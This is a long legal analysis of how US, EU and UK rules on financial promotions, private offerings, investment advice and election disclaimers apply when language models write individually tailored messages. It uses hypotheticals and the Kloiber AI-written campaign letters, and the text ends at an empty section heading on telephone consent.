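Hypothetical performance is the main exception to the one-on-one exclusion. It includes projected and targeted returns, which describe what an investment might earn. If an adviser offers its services to one person and includes such figures, the message is normally an advertisement, even if nobody else receives anything like it. The SEC exempts messages to investors in private funds and to people who asked for the figures without the adviser encouraging them to ask.

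This part of the rule depends on what a message contains, so an adviser can't avoid it by varying the wording. A language model could write 5,000 completely different letters, and each would be an advertisement if it offered advisory services and told an ordinary client what her savings might grow to.

Brokers are getting a similar rule. FINRA has long banned projections in all messages, including correspondence, with three narrow exceptions. The SEC approved a fourth on 15 October 2026, according to *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026). A securities lawyer quoted in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) says the new exception's conditions come "nearly word for word" from the SEC's rule on hypothetical performance. A firm must have procedures to make sure that a projection is relevant to the likely finances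 and goals of its intended audience, and must explain the assumptions and risks. After receiving comments, FINRA (2026) added a duty to keep records of where each projection came from and dropped some express requirements, including one to say whether the figures allow for fees.

FINRA expects firms to send projections only to investors with the money and expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to a mass audience. A model with access to a client's finances can make a projection highly relevant to her, and the firm would treat her as the only audience for her letter. But the 5,000 letters could also be counted together, as projections sent to a mass audience. FINRA could avoid this dispute by looking at expertise. If the clients are ordinary savers who can't evaluate a projection, the firm generally shouldn't send them one, however many of them it writes to.

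### The proposal to end mandatory approval

In July 2026, FINRA proposed a larger change that would let firms decide which retail communications need advance approval. Under *Communications with the Public* (2026; Regulatory Notice 26-14), each firm would set out its choices in written procedures. A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff, monitor what they sent and keep evidence that it had done both. Firms already review their institutional communications under much the same standard.

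The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider. Apparent tailoring is the fifth. The others are:

- the complexity of the product
- the qualifications of whoever prepared the message
- whether it recommends or promotes something
- whether it promotes an affiliate's or another outside party's product
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and method of distribution
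- any history of problems with the firm's or its staff's communications

FINRA doesn't explain the tailoring factor or say outright that tailoring makes a message riskier. That is the natural reading, because its list of factors is meant to direct attention to higher-risk messages. But a firm might argue that a letter tailored to a client's circumstances is less likely to mislead her than a general one.

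The proposal leaves a larger gap because the eight factors apply to retail communications and the threshold stays at 25. If the 5,000 letters are correspondence, the firm doesn't have to consider the tailoring factor, even though the letters are about as tailored as a mailing can be. The factor would help mainly with messages that exceed the threshold anyway, such as a letter that adds a few personal paragraphs to a fixed text.

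The proposal would still make the classification matter less. The firm's own procedures would govern advance review however the message was classified, and FINRA would delete the special disclosure requirements for recommendations in retail communications. Filing would remain an important difference. A principal would still have to approve a message before the firm filed it, so if the fund letters were a retail communication, a principal would have to approve them within 10 business days of first use, possibly after the clients had read them.

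To support the proposal, FINRA published figures on the filings its rules required from 2023 to 2025. Firms filed 4,501 retail communications before first use, and 24% were noncompliant. They filed another 172,898 after first use, and 10% were noncompliant. FINRA counts technical faults as well as substantive ones, so a noncompliant communication was not necessarily deceptive.

New firms explain most of the difference. They made 1,295 of the filings before first use, and about 69% of those were noncompliant, or roughly four-fifths of all the noncompliant filings in that group. The 24% therefore reflects inexperience more than any danger common to messages that firms must file early. The 10% figure is more relevant to the proposal. A principal had to approve each of those messages before the firm filed it, so approval failed to prevent thousands of faults. But FINRA does not report how many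 faults principals caught, so it is hard to tell how much protection investors would lose. FINRA expects no material loss, though it accepts that some messages may get less oversight.

The filing system would also handle individually written letters badly. If the broker filed all 5,000 letters separately, that one mailing would equal nearly 9% of the filings made after first use in an average year. FINRA staff took an average of 15 business days to review such filings in 2025. FINRA says it is exploring AI for its own reviews and that firms may use AI to help supervise their messages if they vet, test and monitor the tools.

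Several commenters supported the proposal. Mannello, in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, backed the effort to modernise the rule. So did the International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT), which focused on the qualifications of the people who prepare messages and disclosed that it issues credentials itself. Arroyave, who has worked on firms' compliance with communications rules, strongly supported risk-based supervision but thought FINRA had underestimated the earlier step of capturing messages, since a firm can't review a message it hasn't captured. He also found too little guidance on governing the technology involved.

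The comment most relevant to tailored letters is *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, by a specialist in the risks of financial models. Gupta thinks the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces its messages, not about the choice between advance approval and risk-based supervision. This test suits the broker's mailing because the letters share a model and a set of instructions, even if they share almost no text. An examiner could run the system on invented clients and read the resulting messages. That might reveal a tendency to play down fees, but it could easily miss a single false statement to a real client.

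Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA does not appear to have taken the proposal further by early December. FINRA would need the SEC's approval to change the rule. The amendment on projections took eight months from filing to approval.

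## Private share offerings and personal investment advice

A company that offers shares to the American public must normally register the offering with the SEC and publish detailed information about its business and finances. Registration is slow and expensive, so start-ups usually rely on an exemption for private offerings. The most widely used one bans general solicitation, or offering the shares to people at large. Whether an offer breaks the ban depends mainly on whether the company already had a relationship with the recipient, so a start-up gains little by having a language model word each offer differently. Rules on investment advice, by contrast, largely exempt mass publications, but a publisher who tailors a newsletter to each reader may take on an adviser's duties.

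### Which investors need protection

In the late 1940s Ralston Purina, which made animal feed and breakfast cereal, sold unregistered shares to hundreds of its employees. It called them key employees, although the buyers included a stenographer, an electrician and a stock clerk. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953) that the exemption for private offerings depended on whether the people receiving the offer needed the protection of registration. Investors "able to fend for themselves" did not need it, but the company hadn't shown that its employees could get the kind of information registration would have given them. The Court declined to set a maximum number of offers. The SEC could use a number to decide which offerings to investigate, but even an offering to a few people could be public.

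In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which gives companies more definite conditions. Its Rule 502(c) contains the ban on general solicitation. Berman, Go and colleagues point out in *General Solicitation and General Advertising* that SEC rules don't define the term. Rule 502(c) only gives examples, such as newspaper advertisements, broadcasts, and seminars that people attend because of such advertising.

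SEC staff have filled the gap with letters and published answers. The staff set no maximum number of recipients, although a large number counts against the company. They also treat an offer as outside the ban if the company already had a "pre-existing, substantive relationship" with the recipient. Rule 502(c) doesn't mention relationships. Leisner, a securities lawyer, traces the idea to a 1982 staff letter.

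Rule 506(b) bans general solicitation but lets a company sell to up to 35 people who are not accredited investors and any number who are. Since 2013, Rule 506(c) has allowed general solicitation if every buyer is accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to verify this. Individuals usually qualify as accredited through an income above $200,000 a year or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home.

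### An AI agent writes to 2,000 strangers

Suppose a battery start-up wants to raise $3 million under Rule 506(b). Its AI agent, a language model that can search the web and send email by itself, finds 2,000 surgeons, engineers and business owners and reads what they have published. It then emails a surgeon about his articles on pacemakers and the owner of a trucking firm about the price of diesel. Every email states the share price and invites the recipient to invest, but otherwise no two have a sentence in common.

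The start-up's best argument comes from staff guidance reproduced in *SEC Issues Modified CDI's on Private Placements and Offering Exemptions* (Pear, 2025). Under that guidance, a company is more likely to be engaged in general solicitation if it contacts many people who lack financial experience or a prior relationship with it "through impersonal, non-selective means of communication". The start-up could argue that its agent selected each recipient and wrote something personal. It could also cite the staff's statement, quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on General Solicitations*, that a prior relationship is "one means, but not the exclusive means" of showing that there was no general solicitation.

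This argument would probably fail. The surgeon's articles help the agent interest him in batteries, but they don't show that he can judge an unproven company or afford to lose his money. The staff guidance does allow offers to some strangers, mainly members of informal networks of experienced investors. A member who knows the company may introduce it to the others, and the company may have good reason to believe that they are experienced too. The start-up's case is different because nobody introduced it to its 2,000 recipients.

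More research would not solve the problem. The agent might learn from property records and company filings that the trucking firm's owner is rich and has invested in several start-ups, but the company's first contact with her would still be an offer, so they would have no prior relationship.

If the start-up lost the exemption and had no other, its buyers could demand their money back. It could have sent the same 2,000 emails under Rule 506(c), provided that it sold only to accredited investors and verified their status. Berman and colleagues warn that a company using Rule 506(c) cannot fall back on the general statutory exemption for private offerings if it fails to meet a condition such as verification.

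### Whether a conversation can create the relationship

The start-up could instead establish the relationship first. According to Leisner, a company may contact any number of strangers, even by mass mailing or cold calling, as long as it makes no offer until the relationship exists. The agent could ask the 2,000 people whether they would like to discuss private investing, talk for several weeks with those who reply, and offer shares only to those who seem able to evaluate them.

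The nearest precedent is the SEC's *Citizen VC, Inc* (2015), which concerned a venture capital firm that planned to offer investments to members of a password-protected website. SEC staff agreed that the quality of the relationship between a company and a prospective investor matters most. A relationship is substantive if the company, or someone acting for it, has enough information to evaluate the person's finances and sophistication "and does, in fact, evaluate" them. Staff set no minimum period, and said that a company couldn't rely solely on a short questionnaire. They also noted that Citizen VC would not show people any investment while deciding whether to admit them.

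JD Supra's *Matchmaker, Matchmaker, Make Me a 506(b)* attributes the favourable reply partly to the probing questions that Citizen VC's online system asked. An AI agent could probably ask better questions than a fixed form. It could ask the surgeon how he valued his last investment, press him on a vague answer and notice if he contradicted what he had said the week before.

But his answers would still be self-reported, and SEC staff have long distrusted self-certification. Berman and colleagues explain that in a letter to the broker E.F. Hutton, the staff found a questionnaire and a new-client form insufficient because both relied entirely on what investors reported. Citizen VC had told the staff that it would also telephone prospective members and use credit reporting services to check their identity and finances. The battery start-up would be wise to collect some outside evidence too. It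 would also need to show that its agent turned some people away, because approving everyone who kept talking would not be a real evaluation.

It may be harder to stop the agent from making an offer too soon. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, to include publicity that arouses interest in a company's securities before a sale. Over several weeks, many of the people talking to the agent will ask what it is selling. If it describes the coming share sale to any of them before evaluating that person, it may have made an offer to a stranger. A human salesperson could make the same mistake, but would have far fewer conversations and so fewer chances to make it.

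The timing is also uncertain, because the relationship must exist before the offering begins and the SEC hasn't clearly settled when an offering begins. Leisner suggests it might begin as soon as the company has fixed its terms, in which case a start-up that was already raising its $3 million could not add new people. Alternatively, it might begin separately for each investor when the company makes that person an offer. SEC staff accepted something like the second reading for a private fund that sold continuously and made each new investor wait 30 days, but a start-up selling shares in a single round has less reason to expect the same treatment.

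Under the staff's criteria, a long automated conversation could supply much of what a relationship requires, and might be enough if the company checked the answers against outside evidence. But the Citizen VC letter offers limited support for this, because the firm planned to use people as well as software, and the staff warned that different facts might lead them to a different conclusion.

### How the ban has loosened

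The JOBS Act of 2012, a law meant to help businesses raise money, directed the SEC to lift the ban for some offerings, which it did through Rule 506(c). Companies seldom used the rule at first. Akin Gump's *SEC Staff Provides Guidance on Private Offerings to Accredited Investors* explains that companies found the SEC's examples of verification too burdensome and its general standard too risky.

In March 2025 SEC staff accepted an easier method of verification. A company can generally treat a buyer as verified if an individual invests at least $200,000, or a legal entity at least $1 million. The buyer must state in writing that he is accredited and that no third party is financing the minimum investment, and the company must not know otherwise. Fifteen individuals investing $200,000 each would supply the battery start-up's whole $3 million. If a surgeon wanted to invest $20,000, the start-up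 would have to verify his status another way. Akin Gump reported that most private offerings still relied on Rule 506(b), so the ban continues to affect many companies.

The SEC may loosen the ban further. Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) lists easier solicitation under Rule 506(b) among the changes that could follow from the agency's July agenda. That agenda set an October target for a proposal on private offerings, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*, but the SEC does not appear to have published one by early December. On 30 September the SEC (2026) asked for comments on letting people qualify as accredited by passing an exam or holding a credential, such as a licence as a certified public accountant. This would leave the ban in place but let companies using Rule 506(c) sell to more of the people they reach.

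A proposal for certain crypto investments would go much further. Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) describes an exemption that would let start-ups raise up to $5 million over four years through general solicitation, if they notified the SEC and published regular disclosures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets* adds that buyers would not need to be accredited. An AI agent could then approach 2,000 strangers, rich or poor, and sell to anyone who replied.

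These changes make the relationship test less important and the content of each message more important. Verifying that the surgeon is rich does not correct a false statement in the email sent to him. Akin Gump warns that companies using Rule 506(c) can face fraud claims over their public statements and should consider reviewing those statements beforehand. For the battery start-up, such a review would raise the same problem as the broker's 5,000 letters.

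### When a tailored newsletter becomes advice

Christopher Lowe published investment newsletters in New York. In 1981, the SEC revoked his registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour. The federal law on advisers excludes publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The majority concluded that Congress meant to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". It held that Lowe's newsletters fell outside the law as long as his communications with subscribers remained entirely impersonal.

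Suppose a similar newsletter has 5,000 subscribers, who tell the publisher their age, job and investments. The publisher writes one issue and has a language model rewrite it for each subscriber. A nurse might get comparisons with hospital life, and an engineer more figures. If both read the same opinions about the same shares, the advice probably remains impersonal, because the model has tailored only the explanation.

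If the model generates advice for the nurse to sell a third of her shares because she retires in two years, that is the kind of advice the Court said Congress meant to regulate. The publisher would probably need to register as an adviser, unless another exemption applied, and would owe her a duty to act in her interest.

The difficult case lies between these. The publisher might recommend 40 shares in the full issue and have the model show each subscriber the five that best suit her existing investments. Choosing five shares to suit the nurse's portfolio is a large part of what she would pay an adviser to do, though the publisher could say that it gives everyone the same opinions and only saves them some reading. *Lowe* doesn't settle the question. The publisher would have a stronger argument if it also sent every subscriber the full list, because it could then point to a common publication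 with a general circulation.

The European Union draws this line more precisely. Under a 2017 regulation, a personal recommendation must be to do something specific, such as buy or sell a particular financial instrument. The firm must also present it as suitable for the investor or base it on her circumstances. A recommendation "issued exclusively to the public" doesn't count, but according to the regulation's introductory text, one emailed to a specific person may.

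In the EU, a recommendation is personal if it is either presented as suitable for the client or based on her circumstances, so even superficial tailoring can create legal duties. A firm might recommend the same bond fund to all 5,000 subscribers, but use its model to tell the nurse that the fund is right for her because she is about to retire. The firm has then presented the fund as suitable for her, even if it never considered her circumstances. It would have to learn enough about her finances, experience and goals to judge whether the fund was suitable, and explain its judgment in a written report. An American publisher might argue that the same newsletter was still impersonal, since everyone got the same recommendation. The selection of five shares would probably be a personal recommendation in the EU as well, because the model based it on her investments.

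### One-off promotions and targeted support in Britain

A business in the United Kingdom that is not authorised to provide financial services generally commits an offence if it invites people to invest, unless an authorised firm approves the invitation or an exemption applies. One exemption, in an order of 2005, covers one-off communications. A letter or email qualifies if it meets three conditions:

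- it goes to one recipient, or to one group expected to invest jointly
- the sender chose the product with regard to the recipient's particular circumstances
- it is not part of an "organised marketing campaign"

A message that meets only some of these conditions may still qualify, because the conditions then become factors to weigh.

If the battery start-up sent its 2,000 emails to people in Britain, each email would have a single recipient. But the start-up tailors only the sales pitch and offers everyone the same shares. The emails also look very much like an organised campaign, since one agent sends them all for the same purpose. An intermediary whose agent picked a different investment for each person would have a stronger case under the second condition but the same problem with the third.

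The campaign condition applies no matter how much the wording varies, which makes it better suited to tailored mass mail than FINRA's count of recipients. But it is only one factor when the other conditions are not all met, and the order doesn't define a campaign. A sender whose agent wrote to a few people each week, in response to events in their lives, could argue that each message was separate.

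The order also treats an "interactive dialogue" differently from a letter or email. If the start-up's agent began such a dialogue unasked, the start-up would need reasonable grounds to believe that the recipient understood the risks and expected the contact, and it could hardly have such grounds if the recipient were a stranger.

Before the UK's targeted support regime began in April 2026, a firm that suggested a particular investment to a customer because of her situation risked giving a personal recommendation, with all the duties that follow. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, now lets firms with the right permission make suggestions designed for groups of people with similar needs. For example, a firm might prepare a suggestion for savers who hold a lot of cash, have no expensive debts and won't need the money for years. The firm must check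 that a customer belongs to the group, but it doesn't have to examine all her finances.

A firm could presumably have a language model explain that suggestion differently to each saver, because the suggestion itself would still be based on the group. If the model proposed a different fund to one saver because her husband was ill, the firm would be moving back into individual advice. Even if the suggestion stayed the same, an explanation full of details about her life could make her think someone had assessed her whole situation, so the firm would have to make clear that the suggestion was designed for a group. The regime doesn't help the battery start-up, which is not an authorised firm and still has to satisfy the test for one-off promotions or find another exemption.

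## Election messages in the United States

American political committees must state who paid for the letters, calls and emails they send in bulk. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, generally counts these messages together only if they are identical or substantially similar, a condition the securities rules do not contain. A campaign that writes a different letter to every voter could therefore argue that it may leave the notice off. The strength of that argument depends on how much the letters differ, which is hard to judge even for a real mailing such as the one David Kloiber sent in Kentucky.

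### More than 500 similar messages

Under federal rules, more than 500 identical or substantially similar pieces of mail sent within any 30 days count as a mass mailing, and more than 500 such calls within 30 days count as a phone bank. The Federal Election Commission's *Advertising and disclaimers*, a guide for campaigns, lists both as "public communications", along with broadcast and newspaper advertisements, billboards and paid online advertisements. A political committee, such as a candidate's campaign organisation, must put a disclaimer on every public communication it makes, even one that doesn't ask for votes or money.

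The disclaimer on a candidate's own letter can be as short as "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee". It must be easy to read and appear in a printed box, apart from the rest of the text. A group acting independently must give its full name and an address, telephone number or website, and state that no candidate authorised the letter.

The category also affects which campaign finance rules apply. If an outside group plans a public communication with a candidate, the FEC may treat the cost as a contribution to that candidate, subject to limits. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limits on coordinated spending by political parties, but other groups still face them. State parties must use money raised under federal limits to pay for public communications that promote or attack a federal candidate. A tailored mailing that fell outside the definition of a public communication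 might therefore avoid these rules as well as the disclaimer requirement.

Exceeding the threshold has fewer legal consequences for email. A political committee must add a disclaimer once it sends more than 500 substantially similar emails, and the FEC's guide doesn't limit the count to a 30-day period. But the guide doesn't treat email as a public communication, so exceeding 500 emails doesn't trigger the rules about coordination and state party money.

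### The sentence about templates

Congress set the basic definition of a mass mailing in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, a law largely about "soft money", meaning political donations outside the federal limits. The statute, as quoted in an analysis from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, defines a mass mailing as more than 500 "identical or substantially similar" pieces of mail within 30 days, and does not mention templates.

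Under the FEC's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, letters are substantially similar if they share "substantially the same template or language" but "vary in non-material respects", such as the recipient's "name, occupation, or geographic location". One way to apply this definition is to remove the personal details from two letters and see whether the remaining text is substantially the same.

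Congress gave the Federal Election Commission (FEC) 90 days to write its soft-money rules, so the FEC shortened the usual period for public comment, according to its *Prohibited and Excessive Contributions* (2002). It published its proposals on 20 May, held a hearing in early June and adopted the rules on 22 June.

Reformers wanted the FEC to cover political email as well. According to the Federalist Society's analysis, which found no legal basis for this, the agency declined because Congress had mentioned only mail and fax. In 2002 the FEC read "similar" fairly generously, which would help an official who wanted to count AI-written letters together. But it kept closely to the media that Congress had listed, which would hinder an official who wanted to cover text messages.

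The rules on mass mailings and phone banks each have a sentence about templates. The email rule doesn't define similarity, so a committee would have slightly more room to argue that 10,000 customised emails were not alike. But the FEC would probably interpret similarity the same way in all three rules.

### How Kloiber wrote to Kentucky voters

Kloiber, a former Lexington council member, was one of several Democrats seeking an open seat in Congress in the 19 May 2026 primary. He was behind in fundraising and in the few public polls when he sent his letters. He and a friend, Tom Szczygielski, told the Lexington Herald-Leader how they had produced the letters, and Government Technology republished the newspaper's article.

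They started with voter files, which campaigns commonly buy, and used software to search the web for details such as a voter's work history. Before passing this information to their AI app, they replaced each name with a number. The app, based on Kloiber's writing and speech, composed a letter in his voice. It linked the voter's work, neighbourhood or voting history to one of a handful of bills he planned to introduce. Another system then put the names and identifying details back. The two men built the app with OpenClaw, open-source software for creating AI agents, and mostly used one custom-built computer with a graphics card designed for gaming.

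Replacing names with numbers probably protected some voters less than others. Few people in Lexington translate Euripides and run a book giveaway, so anyone who saw those facts could have identified Diane Arnson Svarlien.

If there were 20,000 letters, the $500 of energy comes to about 2.5 cents per letter, and the total cost of nearly $50,000 comes to just under $2.50 per letter. Printing and postage presumably account for much of the difference, and a campaign that used email would avoid both.

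Kloiber also wrote a code of conduct for the app that emphasised truthfulness, the protection of voters and their data, and human authority. The app still wrongly called Mike McKinley's wife a nurse, but Kloiber said that he and Szczygielski could direct it to check letters for invented facts.

Recipients disagreed about whether the letters were charming or intrusive. One wrote to Kloiber that his message stood apart from the usual rhetoric because it contained concrete proposals. Erin Petrey, a rival candidate, said that several of her supporters were worried about how much personal information was publicly available, and that one who had received a letter with her son found it "creepy". Kloiber looked up the people who had complained to him and said that most of their letters mentioned little more than their street and that they had voted in the last two primaries. If he is right, people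 complained about some of the least tailored letters.

Zach Dembo won the primary with 39.6% of the vote, according to Branch Politics' *Kentucky US Representative, District 6, Democratic Primary*. Kloiber got 4.5%, or 3,041 votes. Even if he sent only 20,000 letters and all his voters received one, more than four in five recipients did not vote for him. This doesn't prove the letters failed, because Dembo led the field in fundraising and spending throughout, according to the Kentucky public radio station WEKU (2026), and Kloiber had no similar group of voters without letters to compare with the recipients.

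### Whether his letters were a mass mailing

Most of the definition is easy to apply. Kloiber mailed far more than 500 letters, and he seems to have sent them close together. Spreading them out would have been impractical, because a mailing of 20,000 takes more than three years at 500 letters every 30 days. It is harder to decide whether the letters were substantially similar.

The FEC could point out that Kloiber tailored his letters to people's work and neighbourhoods, and that its rule lists occupation and location as examples of immaterial changes. Voting history isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive. Kloiber himself described the app as "customizing" letters and "ordering my words", which sounds like one letter in many versions. All the letters also had the same signature and purpose, and drew on the same few bills.

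The FEC would need to show only that 501 of the letters were similar. If Kloiber wrote about five bills, a mailing of 20,000 would average 4,000 letters per bill. The FEC might easily find 501 about the same bill that mentioned only a street and a voting record and otherwise made much the same case. Those letters would need a disclaimer, though Svarlien's might not.

Kloiber's lawyer could reply that the sentence about templates assumes a shared text, and that the app composed each letter separately. The letter to Svarlien said that bringing Euripides to a Lexington reader "takes a discipline most people never see", and connected her book giveaway with helping families. Little of the letter would remain without the details about her, because it built its argument around her occupation, which a mail-merge letter would only mention. Kloiber also promoted different bills to different voters,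 and a candidate's proposals are material to a voter in any ordinary sense of the word.

The FEC might argue that these differences are immaterial because the disclaimer exists to tell voters who paid, and the same committee paid for every letter. By that reasoning, no difference between letters from one sender could ever be material, and the word "similar" would have no effect.

On the facts Kloiber and the recipients have described, the FEC would probably have the stronger case on many of the simpler letters, but not on letters like Svarlien's. Letters would be harder to fit within the definition if a campaign had detailed information about every voter and told its model not to reuse sentences. The FEC would have to get the letters from the sender to find out which kind of mailing it was dealing with, because each recipient has only one.

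The gap mattered little for Kloiber, because he signed his letters, so readers knew who was behind them, and a disclaimer would have added only one printed line. He also considered and rejected a notice about his use of AI, which the federal disclaimer rules don't require. The gap matters more if an outside group sends thousands of individually written letters attacking a candidate and doesn't identify itself. A political committee would still have to report its spending to the FEC, but a voter who received an unsigned letter would have trouble connecting it to the report.

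### Whether the catch-all applies

Even if the letters are not a mass mailing, they might still be public communications, because the definition ends with "any other form of general public political advertisement". Tens of thousands of paid letters asking for votes are political advertising in the everyday sense. Congress couldn't list every future form of advertising and may have included the phrase to cover cases like this one.

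The word "other" makes that argument difficult. The list already includes mail, but only mailings of more than 500 similar pieces. If dissimilar letters counted under the catch-all, the conditions Congress placed on mail would mean very little. The FEC could try to preserve part of them by applying the catch-all only to mailings of more than 500 letters, but it would still be removing Congress's requirement that the letters be similar.

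The FEC has also been cautious about applying the catch-all phrase. In 2024 it advised a group called Texas Majority PAC that paid door-to-door canvassing was not a public communication, even though canvassers can take the same script and leaflets to many homes. The group could plan its canvassing with candidates without the FEC treating it as a coordinated communication. If the phrase doesn't cover thousands of scripted doorstep conversations, it is unlikely to cover thousands of letters that differ from one another.

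### California's 200 letters and the broadcast rule

The California Fair Political Practices Commission's regulation *Definitions. Mass Mailing* defines a mass mailing as more than 200 substantially similar pieces sent in a calendar month. Candidates' committees and political parties that send one must put "Paid for by" next to the sender's name, in the same size and colour. Advertisements from most other committees come under a separate disclosure law. A candidate for Congress doesn't have to follow state disclaimer rules in a letter that concerns only federal elections, so California's threshold matters mainly in state and local races.

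California counts letters by calendar month, which creates a small loophole. A campaign could post 200 identical letters on 31 January and another 200 on 1 February without sending a mass mailing, whereas the federal rule counts letters sent in any 30-day period. California's regulation also doesn't define "substantially similar", which leaves both sides more room to argue about tailored letters. Its lower threshold does little to address tailoring. If a model writes 20,000 letters with little in common, the sender reaches neither California's threshold of 200 similar letters nor the federal threshold of 500.

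Federal law treats broadcasting differently. In the 2002 act, Congress created a category called electioneering communications, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) applied that October to broadcast, cable and satellite advertisements. For a congressional race, the category covers an advertisement that refers to a candidate, runs within 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election, and could reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state. Anyone who spends more than $10,000 in a year on such advertisements must report it to the FEC within a day.

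This test depends on how many people an advertisement could reach, so it doesn't require comparing one advertisement with another. A similar test for mail would count the households in a campaign and ignore the wording, although a threshold of 50,000 might have been too high to cover Kloiber. The test would also need to specify that the count covers the whole campaign. If a cable company showed every household its own version of an advertisement, no single version could reach 50,000 people, and a sponsor might argue that even the broadcast rule didn't apply.

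### Text messages and unpaid posts

The FEC's list of public communications doesn't mention text messages. A text is not mail or fax, the phone-bank rule refers to calls, and a separate disclaimer rule covers only email. In 2002 the FEC advised the company Target Wireless that short text advertisements needed no disclaimer. It relied on an exception for small items, such as bumper stickers and pens, that have no convenient room for one. Phones at the time showed at most 160 characters on a screen, so the reasoning is less convincing for the long texts that campaigns send now. But no federal rule clearly requires a disclaimer on them.

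The guide might cover texts if read very literally, because it says public communications include messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, application or "digital device". A campaign that pays a company to text voters is, in a sense, paying to place messages on other people's phones. But the phrase more naturally refers to paying for access to someone else's advertising space, such as a banner on a news site, and campaigns don't pay voters for space on their phones. Rules about consent to calls and texts apply separately.

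The law's treatment of online messages also depends on payment. A candidate's post to a million followers isn't a public communication if nobody pays to promote it, and neither is a free direct message sent to all of them. But if the campaign committee sends much the same email to 501 of those followers, the email needs a disclaimer. So does the committee's public website, however few people visit it. A campaign could use a language model to send every follower a different direct message, but varying the words wouldn't help it avoid a disclaimer, because identical messages would be exempt too.

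### AI conversations in the 2026 midterms

Dozens of campaigns in 2026 were using AI to text voters, although Kloiber called his letter-writing app the first of its kind. The company Convos helped 10 campaigns in 2025. It told NPR in July 2026 that it had reached about half its target of more than 100 campaigns for that year.

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos advises campaigns to open with an introduction and a question. Co-founder Andrew Missey contrasts this with sending a "big block of information followed by a link" (Campaigns & Elections, *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*). Another co-founder, Tom Carroll, told Deseret News (2026) that voters could text the same number again anytime during the campaign. The company trains its models on the candidate's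 website, past remarks and preferred talking points, and Carroll says they reply within 30 seconds in any language.

Vector Political, another vendor, said that about 5% to 10% of people answer its texts and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages, so between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 recipients have a long conversation. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. That is well below its reply rate, perhaps because some voters get several texts or because a one-word answer doesn't count as a conversation. The figures come from a company that sells the service, and its clients generally prefer not to discuss their use of it in public.

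Some candidates used AI even though they disliked it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, opposed new data centres that lacked local support and described himself as "personally pretty against AI". But his campaign used chatbots to text voters, a choice he called probably the most complicated decision of the race. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about. NPR adds that campaigns use these answers to shape later messages. A voter who mentions her rent may therefore receive a later message about it.

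A test based on whether messages are much the same would cover current campaign texting more easily than Kloiber's letters, because the first text goes out to many people in much the same words. If the FEC extended its email rule to texts, it could require a disclaimer in that first text, and a voter who replied would already know who had paid for the conversation. The requirement would stop working if a model wrote a different opening text for each voter, and it wouldn't help anyone check what the model wrote afterwards. Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides organising and fundraising technology to progressive campaigns, warned NPR that a bot might give voters false information, or that people could get it to produce horrific messages in the candidate's voice.

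His company competes with AI vendors. So does Peerly, whose chief executive, Josh Justice, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Justice said campaigns should at least tell people immediately that they are talking to a bot, which some states already require.

Phone calls raise the issue of similarity more directly. In 2023 the Pennsylvania candidate Shamaine Daniels used her multilingual AI caller to make thousands of calls. Its developers described the calls as interactive and "customized to each recipient" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Her campaign could have argued that no two calls were alike, but calls from human volunteers also vary with what the voter says, and a shared script is what makes them similar. The FEC could treat instructions to an AI caller as a script if they included an opening speech and a list of points to make. This would be harder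 if the campaign gave the model only some facts about the candidate, without specifying an opening or which points to make.

### Whether the FEC can act

On 7 December 2026, the FEC did not have enough members to rule on AI-tailored election messages. It had two, both Democrats, and needed four to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, who looked likely to be confirmed.

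The agency had lacked a quorum since spring 2025, so Kloiber could not have obtained an opinion on his letters before he sent them. Staff continued to process routine reports, but more than 300 enforcement matters had piled up, about a third of them nearing the five-year limit on civil penalties. Commissioners facing that backlog may not prioritize a dispute about whether two letters are substantially similar.

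In 2024 the FEC considered banning or regulating deepfakes and concluded that its rules already prohibited the "fraudulent misrepresentation" that AI can make possible (Spotlight PA, 2026). Those rules might help against someone who sends letters while pretending to be a candidate. They have little bearing on Kloiber, who sent letters in his own name, or on a campaign whose authorised chatbot imitates its own candidate.

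Confirming the two nominees would give the FEC a quorum, but the commissioners might still not reach a decision. Opening an investigation or penalising a violation takes four votes, according to *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement from the political reform advocacy group Issue One. The commission would have two Democrats and two Republicans, and all four would have to agree that a set of individually written letters was one mass mailing.

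## Calls, texts and email

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main US law on unwanted calls and texts, whether a caller needs consent depends mostly on the equipment used, not on the number of recipients or whether they all get the same message. Rewording the message for each person therefore doesn't change whether consent is needed. But Congress described the equipment of that time, and few modern texting systems fit the description, so a company's AI agent can often text strangers without their consent. If the agent phones them and speaks, the company usually needs their consent. Email rules mostly don't depend on equipment, and some depend on how many messages are sent.

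### Consent depends on the equipment

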